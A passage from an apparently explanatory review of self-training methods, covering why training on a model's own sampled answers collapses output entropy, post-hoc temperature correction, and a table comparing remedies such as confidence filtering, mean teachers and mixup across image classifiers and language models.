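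The ordinary training loop broke this balance in two ways. It trained on each sampled answer twice, which pulled the model toward that answer instead of toward its full range of answers. It also excluded the least probable tokens when sampling, so a token with probability 0.96 was always chosen and became even more probable. When Sumit and colleagues removed both features in a single run, the entropy of the model's answers stayed almost constant over five rounds.

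Most of the change in temperature can also be corrected after training, without new labels, by choosing a new temperature that returns the average entropy of the model's predictions to its calibrated starting value. For the focal loss, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.7 to 9.4 points, close to the 9.1 reached by using labels again. The model also kept its better discrimination. But the starting calibration still needs labels, and rescaling can't change which answer the model ranks first.

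### The remedies compared

The table sets the earlier evidence beside the results from language models.

| Remedy | Image classifiers | Language models | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels in the mix | A minimum number per batch cut error from 32.1% to 13.7% with mixup and 500 labels | Tool checks beat ordinary votes in all 15 comparisons, but correct answers did not help on new questions in Sumit and colleagues' test | Adding a few labeled problems to each batch of majority-vote training |
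| Confidence filtering | Raising FixMatch's threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 cut error from 6.4% to 4.8% | The cautious method of Wang and colleagues matched or beat its best rival in 24 of 30 cases, but confident errors still passed | Combining caution about close votes with tool checks |
| Slow-moving teacher | The mean teacher had an error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for the Pi-model, with 250 SVHN labels | Qwen models improved despite many fixed wrong labels | A slowly averaged model against the current one as the source of votes |
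| Protection against one answer | A class-balance term that was too weak allowed error to reach 84% | An exploration bonus kept answers varied, and masking prevented collapse over ten passes | The bonus against giving one answer to every question, and masking in models with more than 7 billion weights |
| Softer targets | Mixup cut error from 52.4% to 32.1% with 500 labels | Accuracy stayed about the same, while confidence changed and sometimes became more informative | The same remedies in majority-vote training, or after a large loss of accuracy |
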